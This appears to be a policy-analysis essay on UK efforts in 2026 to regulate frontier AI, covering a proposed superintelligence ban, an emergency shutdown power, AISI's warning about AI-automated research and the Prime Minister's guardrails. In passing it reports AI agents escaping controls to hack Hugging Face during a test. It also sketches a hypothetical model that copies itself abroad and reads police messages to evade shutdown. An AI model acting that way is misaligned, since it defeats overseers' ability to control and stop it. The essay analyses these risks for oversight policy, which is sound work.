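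Narayan was asking for less than the companies had already promised. Their Seoul commitments covered both development and deployment, but he repeated only the part about deployment, as Michelle Donelan had done in 2024. Some developers have since loosened their promises, which would have been a good reason for a minister to remind them of what they had promised about development. His phrase "adequately control" also left each company to decide what was adequate.

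Concentrating on release has some merit, because millions of people may use a model once it is public, and a government can observe release more easily than training. A rule about release would have been a reasonable first step, but Narayan did not announce one.

He promised that ministers would "use every power at our disposal" and "legislate wherever necessary". The first promise meant little for frontier developers, since ministers had no power to stop a release or a training run. The second sounds firmer than his August statement, but it still left him to decide when a law was necessary. Asked whether British safeguards were futile unless Washington agreed to similar ones, he said Britain would work with its allies and go further than them where public safety required it, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*.

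The Liberal Democrats responded by calling for an immediate pause on the development of superintelligence, to give countries time to write a treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their technology spokeswoman, Victoria Collins, wanted Britain to host a global safety agency. Her proposal would have faced Trump's opposition to international rules, but it did address development, which Narayan's appeal to the companies had left out.

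Developers were asking governments for rules that week in written evidence to Byrne's committee. Anthropic wrote that AI "should not be governed by the industry alone", and OpenAI wrote that democratic governments must ultimately decide the rules and safeguards. Such statements commit a company to little until a government proposes something specific, but they make it harder for ministers to argue that any binding rule would drive developers away.

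### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Narayan's main legislative proposal was to look at strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The bill updates regulations from 2018, according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament. Those regulations require operators of essential services, such as energy, water, transport and health care, to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. The bill would extend them to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT, and would let regulators designate critical suppliers. Operators would have to follow their first notice of an attack with a fuller report within 72 hours. The bill had completed its Commons committee stage by May, according to DSIT (2026), and was in the Lords by October.

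These duties fall on the organisations that need protection. If an agent under test in California broke into a British water company's network, the water company would have to report the intrusion, but the bill would not require the developer to tell anyone in Britain. Perhaps nobody would report a failed attempt. The bill also excludes the public sector, according to written evidence published by UK Parliament, so it would probably not cover an intrusion into a departmental website, like the one in Australia that concerned Narayan.

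Narayan said the government would examine how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Near-miss reports from developers would be valuable because the developer may be the only one who knows that an agent tried to escape a test. They would also give ministers some of the evidence they need to decide when a company should stop. The government also planned to use frontier AI to defend its own systems, building on two trials that had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in them.

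Nuala Polo, public policy lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, criticised ministers for promising only to consider stronger protections, explore changes to the bill and look at near-miss reporting. "There is no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers," she told ITPro. She added that the reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident, not the AI companies.

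Polo was right on each point. The day before the speech, Butcher had relayed a *Telegraph* report that Narayan would announce amendments tightening the rules on reporting AI-related breaches. In the speech, Narayan committed only to exploring the idea. A suitable bill was already in the Lords, so ministers could have proposed a reporting duty for developers without waiting for a new session of Parliament. By then, peers had drafted their own amendment to create an emergency shutdown power.

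## A bill to ban superintelligence and a proposed shutdown power, September to November 2026

About a month before Narayan's speech, Parliament received two proposals for stopping dangerous AI by law. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. By 11 September the government had turned down both.

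### What Sobel's bill would ban

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to make the case for a new law. He told the Commons that AI promised vast benefits for science and medicine, but nobody knew how to keep superintelligence under human control. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes him as saying that a superintelligent system in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

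The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The group's published draft is the best guide to the details, although the text Sobel introduced may differ in places.

The draft would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate a superintelligent system. A developer could commit the development offence by setting out to build one, or by recklessly ignoring a substantial risk that its work would lead to one. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code would be a defence. An individual could be imprisoned for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would normally order the destruction of the model's weights. The Home Secretary would enforce the law and could send inspectors into a company to test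 its systems.

The offences cover only activities in Britain, but ControlAI defined these broadly. An activity counts if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work happens in the country. Google DeepMind's researchers could therefore break the law by designing a training run in London, even if the chips were in the United States.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can defeat, displace or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not mention intelligence. The American bills from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar cover AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A court applying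 ControlAI's definition would have to judge what a machine could do to the British state, but would not have to compare its intelligence with a person's.

### Applying the definition

On the most natural reading of the bill's definition, the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July were not superintelligence. They got past OpenAI's controls and Hugging Face's security, but neither company is among the authorities in the definition, and the agents did no known damage to British national security.

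However, the definition depends on what a system *can* do. A prosecutor could argue that agents able to hack Hugging Face could also disable a British government department, and so make part of the government ineffective. The definition also doesn't require the system to act on its own, so a hacking program used by a hostile state might qualify. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) raises a similar objection to the American proposal, arguing that its sponsors' own account shows that AI already in use has the traits it would ban. Parliament could narrow the British definition to systems that can both act without human direction and resist the authorities' efforts to stop them.

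Suppose a company in Britain trains a model to manage other firms' computer networks. Once in use, the model copies itself to servers in a dozen countries and earns the money to rent them. It also reads police messages, so it can move before officers seize a machine. This system clearly meets the definition, but by then a ban is too late, because an inspector would have had to recognise the danger a year earlier, before the model existed.

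ControlAI deals with this problem through what it calls precursors. Large suppliers of computing power would keep a register of their customers and how much each used. Ministers would also have to prescribe precautions against AI systems getting better, without meaningful human direction, at hacking, manipulating people into causing harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. For example, developers would have to filter their training data and avoid rewarding such behaviour in training. The draft also bans research in which AI systems do much of the work of developing AI without a person approving each main stage. Such research is close to recursive self-improvement, which Burnham described in November as a tipping point.

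Under these rules, an inspector would not need to predict superintelligence. Suppose a company's current model can break into 20 of 100 test networks by itself, and its half-trained successor can break into 35. Most experts would call that a meaningful improvement, which is the draft's test. Work designed to produce such an improvement counts as helping to develop superintelligence, so it would be a crime even if no superintelligence resulted. A company that only wanted a better programming assistant would be in a stronger position, but programming skill carries over to hacking. Once the improvement appeared, a court would presume there had been a substantial risk, and the company's defence would depend on whether it had acted reasonably.

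The bill is therefore much broader than its title suggests and would not apply only to future systems. Developers want each frontier model to be better than the last at programming and at working alone on long tasks, and those gains tend to make it better at hacking too. If Parliament passed the draft as written, companies could still train a model to read medical scans, but frontier training in Britain would probably have to stop for as long as the law lasted. Supporters of a pause may welcome this.

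The draft also has no exemption for safety testers. AISI's researchers try to find out how dangerous a model can become. This can involve training the model further, which might be an offence.

### The second reading

On the day Sobel introduced the bill, the government said it would not back a ban but was "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

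The Commons listed the bill for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, on Friday 13 November. There is no known report of a debate or vote that day, or of a new ministerial statement about the bill. MPs probably never reached it, because bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule usually wait behind those of MPs who won a place in the annual ballot for debating time. When time runs out, one MP can block a remaining bill by shouting "object", and government whips often do.

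Mondaq had predicted that the bill would not get much further without government support. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel acknowledged that his bill might not deliver an international agreement by itself. He wrote that it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep", but ministers have so far had to spend very little time on it.

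### Switching a system off

Clement-Jones's amendment followed one that Sobel had proposed in the Commons in the spring, also with ControlAI's help. Under the wording in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, regulations could give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre, or the AI systems in it, during an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* explained that data centre operators would have to install shutdown equipment and rehearse using it. The government would give them as much notice as possible so that they could challenge the order in the High Court, though it might give none in a fast-moving attack.

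Eleven MPs supported Sobel's amendment, but it was not added to the bill, and he urged the Lords to take it up in the autumn. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* gives another definition of superintelligence, as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The word "autonomously" avoids one of the problems in Sobel's later bill, although a court might struggle to decide what counts as upending international stability.

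Clement-Jones called his version a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could damage critical national infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Mondaq reported that ministers could use it when an AI system or a data centre posed a catastrophic risk to infrastructure, national security or human life.

A shutdown stops the computers running an AI system but does not pause development. The trained model survives as a file, so its owner can restart it when the order ends. Copies elsewhere keep running, and the developer can go on training the next model. A pause on development leaves existing models in use but stops anyone from training a more powerful one. The two measures overlap only if the developer is training a model in the data centre that ministers close. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, had this in mind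 when he said the power would also help if someone was developing superintelligence in Britain.

Sobel's bill contains two powers that would be more useful for stopping development.

| Power | What ministers could stop | Grounds | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension notice (Sobel's bill) | An activity, or the use of particular systems or equipment | A suspected or likely breach of the law, with a risk of contributing to superintelligence | As stated in the notice |
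| Emergency direction (Sobel's bill) | The same | A precursor skill at or near a level that threatens national security | Up to six months, renewable |
| Shutdown order (Sobel's Commons amendment) | A data centre, or AI systems in it | An AI security or operational emergency | Until the operator has dealt with the problem and set up monitoring |

A minister could give an emergency direction even if the company had broken no law, and would have to explain any renewal to Parliament. The power would let the state enforce, at least in Britain, the conditional halt that companies promised at Seoul.

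Some people in the technology industry doubted that a shutdown power would help much. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argued that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so switching them off to stop one agent could do more harm than the agent itself. It also argued that no shutdown power would have prevented the year's incidents, because they came from mistakes in setting up and monitoring systems. It said it would have been better to know which passwords and network connections an agent could use, and to be able to withdraw them.

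That is good advice for preventing an incident, but Clement-Jones wanted a way to contain one that had already begun. The risk of collateral damage is a better objection, since a data centre hosting a rogue agent may also hold hospital records. That risk is a reason to switch off individual systems where possible and to close a whole data centre only if that fails. Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, supported the power but said in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that foreign suppliers could already switch off services Britain depends on. His company would gain if Britain bought more from domestic suppliers, but the American export ban in June had shown the danger was real.

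### The refusal and a partial concession

The Cabinet Office rejected the shutdown power on 11 September, arguing that cutting off British access would leave people abroad free to build or misuse the same models. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), a spokesperson added that companies were responsible for safety and that the government would take a "long-term, science-led approach" to emerging risks. Officials said they were considering further targeted measures, provided these were proportionate.

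On 19 October, a week after Narayan had promised only to explore changes to the cyber bill, the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Regulations would set out the details later, after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described far broader powers under what appears to be the same amendment. By this account, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to test their own models, and penalise those that refused. A developer could come under the law if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. Smith opposed the change and complained that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine it, on Monday 26 October.

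If Smith read the clause correctly, it was the first binding duty on frontier developers that a British government had put before Parliament, more than two years after Labour promised one. It would also partly answer the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint that Narayan's speech contained no obligation on developers. But a right to inspect would not include the power to halt training or a release. It is unclear whether Parliament accepted the clause.

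Smith also worried that regulation would make Britain lose access to new models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. The four-point gap suggests that the EU's stricter rules might delay or block some releases. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so its 7 per cent figure is weak evidence of how many more releases companies would hold back under a testing duty.

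There is no sign that ministers gave way on the shutdown power itself or that peers voted on it. By November, TechRadar was calling the proposal "gone".

### Support in Parliament

In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill to deal with the "scale and seriousness" of AI's threats to human rights, Mondaq reported. It also wanted a single regulator for AI. Ministers were then resisting a similar idea for cyber security, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The committee's report added to the pressure for legislation, but a government could follow much of its advice without limiting frontier development. In the debate over the cyber bill, Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments to give AISI statutory powers, which would have affected frontier companies more.

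Darren Jones, a Labour MP and a senior minister under Starmer, wrote an open letter to Burnham and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. He wanted the UN to act against "the unsafe development of super intelligence" and argued that governments had to step in whether or not the companies' warnings were genuine. Genuine warnings would clearly justify stepping in, but if companies are exaggerating to promote their products, governments need a law against misleading claims, not a treaty. Jones was right that governments should not leave it to the companies to determine whether the warnings are genuine.

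The Liberal Democrats had the clearest position of the opposition parties. One of their peers proposed the shutdown power, and in October their technology spokeswoman called for an immediate pause on developing superintelligence.

The Conservatives, the SNP, Reform UK and the Greens appear to have published no official position on Sobel's bill. Among Conservatives, George Freeman, a former science minister, and Desmond Swayne supported Sobel's shutdown amendment, while Tom Tugendhat opposed legislating. Conservative and SNP politicians also signed the September letter asking Burnham to support the ban, as Stan reported, but they signed as individuals.

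The Conservative front bench made one relevant proposal. On 5 February its technology spokesman, Ben Spencer, moved an amendment to the cyber bill. It would have required organisations reporting an incident to say whether an autonomous system had failed in a way new to a sector, even if they had prevented the harm, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). Eight months later, Narayan promised to look at reporting near misses.

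MPs have had few chances to make the parties commit to a position. The independent MP Iqbal Mohamed opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall in December 2025, but members cannot vote on the subject of a debate there, as Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025) explains.

### Would development simply move abroad?

The Cabinet Office's argument about other countries is its strongest objection to a national ban. If Britain accounts for a share *s* of the world's frontier development, and a fraction *m* of the work it bans moves abroad, a British ban reduces the world total by

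*s* × (1 − *m*).

If Britain does 3 per cent of the world's work that the ban would cover, in line with its small share of computing power, and 80 per cent of that work moves abroad, the world total falls by 0.6 per cent. Even if none moved, the total would fall by only 3 per cent. Britain's share may be higher, because Google DeepMind's researchers are a larger part of the field than Britain's data centres are, but researchers could also relocate more easily than data centres. Either way, a ban confined to Britain would do very little to protect its people.

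The ban would also lose Britain skilled researchers and tax revenue, and AISI might find it harder to recruit people who had worked on frontier models. Supporters can reply that Britain would at least avoid hosting the most dangerous work, which matters if a model is most likely to do damage near where a company builds it. That is plausible for a stolen model or a sabotaged data centre, but not for a system that can copy itself across the internet.

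Britain has accepted this kind of reasoning elsewhere. It produces less than 1 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and some factories move abroad when energy becomes expensive, yet a Labour government made emissions cuts legally binding in 2008, hoping that other countries would follow. The comparison only partly supports Sobel's argument, because each tonne that Britain does not emit slightly reduces global warming even if nobody follows, whereas moving a training run from London to California does not reduce the total amount of training.

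The argument is much weaker as an objection to the shutdown power. Clement-Jones wanted ministers to be able to stop a system running in a British data centre if it was endangering lives or essential services. He did not propose blocking British users' access to models, which was the subject of the spokesperson's sentence. People elsewhere could still misuse the same model, but Britain would have stopped that attack. The power would be useless against a system running entirely abroad, so it could never be Britain's only defence.

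The government's October amendment is also hard to reconcile with its September statement, in which the spokesperson described the problem as if Britain had no influence over development abroad. If ministers can require a foreign developer to accept inspections because a British energy company uses its model, they have some influence. It is limited, because the developer might withdraw from Britain instead of complying, and a company would give up much more by stopping a training run than by admitting an inspector.

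If companies would respond to a British ban by moving to the United States, that is a reason to seek an international ban that includes the United States. Ministers have themselves accepted that the problem is international. One told peers in February that "AI risks do not respect national borders", according to Westminster Brief, and by 30 November the Prime Minister's Office was calling for an urgent international agreement on AI safety.

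Sobel's supporters make the same point. His bill would require the government to seek a worldwide ban, with inspections and ways to put pressure on countries that refused to join. Ministers would have to hold at least two international meetings a year on the subject and report progress to Parliament. The parliamentarians who wrote to Burnham wanted him to begin with "a coalition of the willing" and use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Sobel also cited Geoffrey Irving, the former AISI chief scientist, who thinks that the best plan is not to build superintelligence yet and that the world should try hard to follow it.

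It is harder for them to show that Britain needs to ban superintelligence first. A country that has accepted a rule can ask others to accept it without looking hypocritical, and officials who had enforced it would know what a treaty needed to contain. But if the researchers have already left, Britain has less to offer in negotiations. Parliament could avoid much of this problem by delaying the British ban until named countries, including the United States, had passed equivalent laws. The draft instead brings the ban into force three months after the bill becomes law. Parliament could also adopt the duty to negotiate without the ban, and ministers would then have no reason to object on grounds of displacement.

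The serious objections to an international ban are that Washington and Beijing might not agree to it and that inspectors might not catch cheating. In late September, Sanders and Casar introduced bills that would pause the training of models above 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had written safety rules. Both bills were still in committee in November, according to The Standard, and the Trump administration opposes mandatory licensing. If Congress did pass them, companies could no longer escape a British ban by moving to California. Ministers could have promised to support a ban if the bills passed, with little harm to British industry, but they have not.

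## The Prime Minister's warning and the proposed G20 agreement, September to December 2026

Burnham's main answer to the risks of AI is an international agreement. In September 2026 he promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain took over the G20 presidency, and he reminded MPs of this two months later, according to the transcript published by Byrne. The G20 is a sensible place to negotiate because its members include the United States, China and nearly every other country with a frontier developer. But it cannot make law. Its leaders adopt joint statements by consensus, so one government can hold up a statement, and each government decides how much of it to carry out.

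The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites the *Financial Times*'s view that AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office. In September, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could threaten humanity's survival within ten years. Burnham then faced questions in the Commons, where he acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell. The G20 promise let him respond without changing British law, in the same month that his government refused both the shutdown power and Sobel's bill.

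### The letter from AISI

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November and published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day at his request. He read two passages to MPs. In one, the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". In the other, they concluded that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

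The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, describes how this could happen. AI agents already write code, repair research software and run experiments, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. More capable models can do more of this research, which in turn produces more capable models. Well before recursive self-improvement, faster progress could leave too little time to measure what a model can do and develop safeguards for it.

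The directors used figures from the companies and three years of AISI's own research, according to a summary by the business magazine Inc. Russia. At Anthropic, Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26 per cent of research tasks in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher managed agents that did nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year.

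These changes are large, but the figures measure how much work the companies give to AI, not how much faster the models improve as a result. An agent can spend days on an experiment that yields no new knowledge. The directors acknowledged that many of the figures were the companies' own estimates. Anthropic had found no case of AI developing a new model entirely by itself.

The directors thought even partial automation was dangerous. Agents might produce more code and experiments than people could check, and companies would then have to use other AI systems to check them. Mistakes those systems missed could affect the next generation of models.

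The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as writing that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They also told Burnham that no known method fully ensures that a model acts as its developer intends, according to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*.

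They were much less sure about what would happen next, calling both the future extent of automation and their own conclusion "highly uncertain". A shortage of chips or training data could slow progress, as could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Burnham sounded more confident, saying that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times reported this as a finding of the letter, but the transcript shows it was his own comment.

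This uncertainty is a reason to prepare a way of stopping, since a government that waits until it is sure may find out too late. The directors' next step was more modest, with AISI due to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks on monitoring frontier models, openness about automated research, and managing risks.

### What Burnham told MPs

Burnham presented the letter at his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of Commons select committees. The session began with discussion of a cyberattack on Friday 27 November against the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Officials took services offline, so people could not make or update claims online, but payments continued and there was no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers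 had used AI tools, according to the committee's official transcript.

Byrne then asked about defences against such attacks, about companies using AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop", and about systems advancing faster than anyone could make them safe. In his answer, Burnham read from the letter and said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no numbers, and part of the rise may come from organisations getting better at recognising such attacks. The rise supports stronger cyber defences more than it supports a pause. A pause would deny attackers better tools later, but they could keep using existing models.

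In his answer to Byrne, Burnham said that humans had to remain in control and listed four principles for other countries to discuss, but he did not talk about slowing down. He said he did not want to suggest that "all is doom", and spoke of getting the maximum benefit from AI for humankind. No MP is known to have asked him directly about a pause, although Alex Sobel was among the committee members present.

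Byrne also complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company used AI to keep AI safe. He asked whether the companies would accept the four principles. Burnham replied that he had spoken to the leading laboratories, and that some people there had told him "intervention is needed". According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham had privately asked Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days earlier how concerned they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. His published proposals did not include a way to control that pace.

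### What the guardrails would require

The government published the four guardrails without saying how anyone would enforce them. The first is that AI "does what we want" and that people can notice a failure and intervene. To meet it, a developer would have to train its models to follow instructions reliably, monitor its agents, and be able to cut off their access before they did damage. The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents in July showed that this can be hard even during a test.

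Under the transparency guardrail, developers would tell governments and the public what they knew about the risks and report incidents quickly. Their reports would need to cover models that the public cannot use. According to Inc. Russia, the AISI directors warned that companies increasingly run their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. If developers reported only on released models, governments would learn about risks months late. Negotiators would also have to define an incident and set a deadline for reporting it.

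Independent verification would mean letting outside experts check whether a developer was managing the risks. Burnham told MPs that these experts might work inside the laboratories, but his office left that suggestion out of the published list. An evaluator on the premises could follow a training run in progress, while one working elsewhere might see only the finished model. OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluator, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #197*. Evaluators would also need the right to report what they found, or companies could redact the most important parts.

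Under the guardrail on public benefit, ministers want AI "built for science and medicine" and kept away from bad actors. The first aim would be hard to enforce against the developer of a general-purpose model. The second is a more specific duty, which would require a developer to protect its weights from thieves, check its customers and block dangerous requests. If governments took this duty seriously, they would also have to stop companies from publishing the weights of dangerous models. Chinese developers publish the weights of many models, so China may find this guardrail the hardest to accept.

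The guardrails do not limit a model's capabilities, the computing power used to train it, or the share of research that a company may delegate to AI. Burnham called AI that could build itself "a dangerous tipping point", but a company could keep moving towards that point while reporting its risks, giving evaluators access and monitoring its agents, unless governments interpreted human control more strictly than he has so far.

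### Whether human control implies a halt

Burnham's central principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Taken literally, this would sometimes require developers to stop. If a company cannot show that it would be able to control its next model but builds it anyway, it is relying on luck. If control fails, people may no longer be able to correct the mistake. Developers can be confident of always keeping control only if they wait for good evidence that they can control such a system before building it, or at least before running it.

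AISI's directors had just told Burnham that this evidence did not exist for substantially more capable systems. Their assessment and his principle together make a strong argument for a conditional halt, in which developers would not build those systems until they had better ways to control them.

Burnham has not drawn that conclusion. He seems to mean only that people should watch AI systems and intervene when one goes wrong. This rule is reasonable when they can notice a failure in time and repair the damage, but it offers little protection against a system that hides what it is doing or acts too quickly for anyone to respond. He did not say who should intervene. Because his government refused the shutdown power in September, a British minister would have to rely on the developer to intervene.

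A fair objection to the literal reading is that nobody can prove a complicated system will never fail, so a government that insisted on proof could stop development indefinitely. Aviation regulators instead require manufacturers to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely unlikely, roughly less than one in a billion per flight hour, before a new airliner can carry passengers. AI has no comparable measure of control, but a government could still decide what evidence would be good enough and prohibit the riskiest work until developers produced it.

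OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, think even an obedient system might be impossible to control. In an essay published on the day Burnham spoke, they wrote that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). They proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and developers would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. If they are right, keeping humans in control could mean permanently stopping development at some level of intelligence.

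Such limits would need a reliable measure of intelligence. OpenAI has suggested tracking perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help governments follow progress. Perplexity could help show that models are improving, but not whether people can still control them.

### Byrne's committee and Amodei's essay

Byrne told Burnham that the four principles echoed his committee's report, published 12 days earlier. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. Several match Burnham's list, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of independent checks on companies' safety claims. The committee also found gaps that his list does not cover, such as the lack of controls on training and internal use, and of a power to stop a model's deployment.

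The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody could control, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Developers had told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. The committee found that developers used different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them, as they had under the Seoul commitments.

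Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. This would partly address Matt Clifford's 2025 concern that regulation might damage AISI's relationship with the companies. The companies might still hesitate to share information that could lead the regulator to stop their work, but AISI already depends on their goodwill and cannot act on what it learns.

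The MPs also presented safety rules as good for growth. They estimated that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but argued that people and businesses would not adopt it widely unless they trusted it. This is a plausible argument for regulating the products people use. Whether a pause on training would help growth is less clear, because it might increase public trust but delay better products.

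A British regulator could pause training only in Britain, and the committee noted that most of the leading models came from American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction. The committee therefore began collecting evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027. If Mondaq is right that the next King's Speech will not come before late 2027, the proposed bill would arrive at about the same time as the summit in Manchester. The government's reply to the committee is due by mid-January.

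In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei suggested that the US Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the laboratories. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training runs or releases. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, according to Axios.

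The waiting period would slow recursive self-improvement without stopping all training. Suppose that a new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one, and that researchers continue with the old model during a wait of *w* days. If nothing else holds them up, the wait delays the next model by

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

If the new model makes research one and a half times as fast, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the company's research by 20 to 30 days. If it makes research five times as fast, the delay is 48 to 72 days. The rule would therefore have the greatest effect when AI was contributing most to its own development. Even then, the delay could never be longer than the wait, so a government that needed years to solve a safety problem would have to use its power to block training.

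Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. On the first assumption above, that would set the company back by less than five days. Amodei said the company would use its six-week delay in training the next model to work on security and alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay.

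| | Burnham's guardrails | Byrne's committee | Amodei's essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks on developers | Yes, with no legal duty specified | Required by law | Required by law |
| Using a new model to build the next | No limit | Controls on internal use | Wait of 60 to 90 days |
| State power to stop training | No | Yes, for high-risk training | Yes |
| State power to stop a release | No | Yes | Yes |
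| Where the rules would apply | G20 countries | Britain first, then a global convention | United States |

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that big laboratories could afford to comply but companies making small custom models could not. This is a good objection to applying every rule to every model. Congress could exempt models trained with little computing power, although some small models may also be dangerous, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. Sacks's objection does not apply to a power to halt a handful of very large training runs, because small companies do not do them.

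### The Cabinet committee and the Budget

The new Cabinet committee on AI will give Burnham direct control of the policy. Its decisions can bind the whole government, so it could settle disputes between ministers who want investment and those who want tighter rules. A decision to support a pause would probably go through the committee, but it has no authority over companies. Burnham's office described its purpose as unlocking AI's opportunities "while managing it safely", which does not suggest that he plans to slow development.

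The Prime Minister's Office said the 2026 Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This added to £200 million from the last spending review, for a combined total of £700 million.

Neither total is AISI's budget. In January, ministers said AISI's share of the 2025 spending review was £240 million, more than the £200 million figure Burnham's office gave for the wider programme. The office did not explain the difference, and the two figures may cover different activities or years. It also did not say how much of the new money would go to testing, and cyber defences for schools and hospitals could easily use up most of it. The spending could help Britain detect a dangerous model, but it would not give anyone the power to stop its development.

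Burnham promised to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to commit ministers to reviewing whether its rules should cover public services. He also ordered a rapid review of every department's computer defences and planned to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December. These measures respond to the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, but the AISI directors' warning that companies may lose control of their own systems needs a different response.

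### From Miami to Manchester

Burnham needs the support of President Trump, who disagrees with the premise of his plan. Burnham told MPs that AI companies were worried about the lack of "guardrails, to use President Trump's phrase". Trump had used the word in September to dismiss the idea, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press. Trump wants the United States to win the AI race against China. On 29 September, American companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves. Axios noted that no new laws had followed by the end of November.

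Trump's opposition is the best practical reason for leaving a pause out of the guardrails. The US government might accept independent testing and incident reporting, because its agencies already work with developers on security. It would almost certainly reject a draft requiring American companies to stop training, and China would be unlikely to accept such a limit alone. An agreement on reporting would also give governments information they would need to enforce a pause later.

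Burnham's proposed guardrails already lack limits and penalties, so other countries have little to bargain down. If negotiators weaken them further, the result may be another Bletchley Declaration, a shared warning that obliges no country to stop anything. He could have proposed a halt that took effect only when the United States, China and other leading countries had all agreed to it. That would have answered the concern about rivals without committing Britain to stop alone.

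The companies gave Burnham some useful support. Hassabis endorsed his call for a global agreement and said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". Burnham could now ask Hassabis to repeat his January offer to support a pause if others joined. Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

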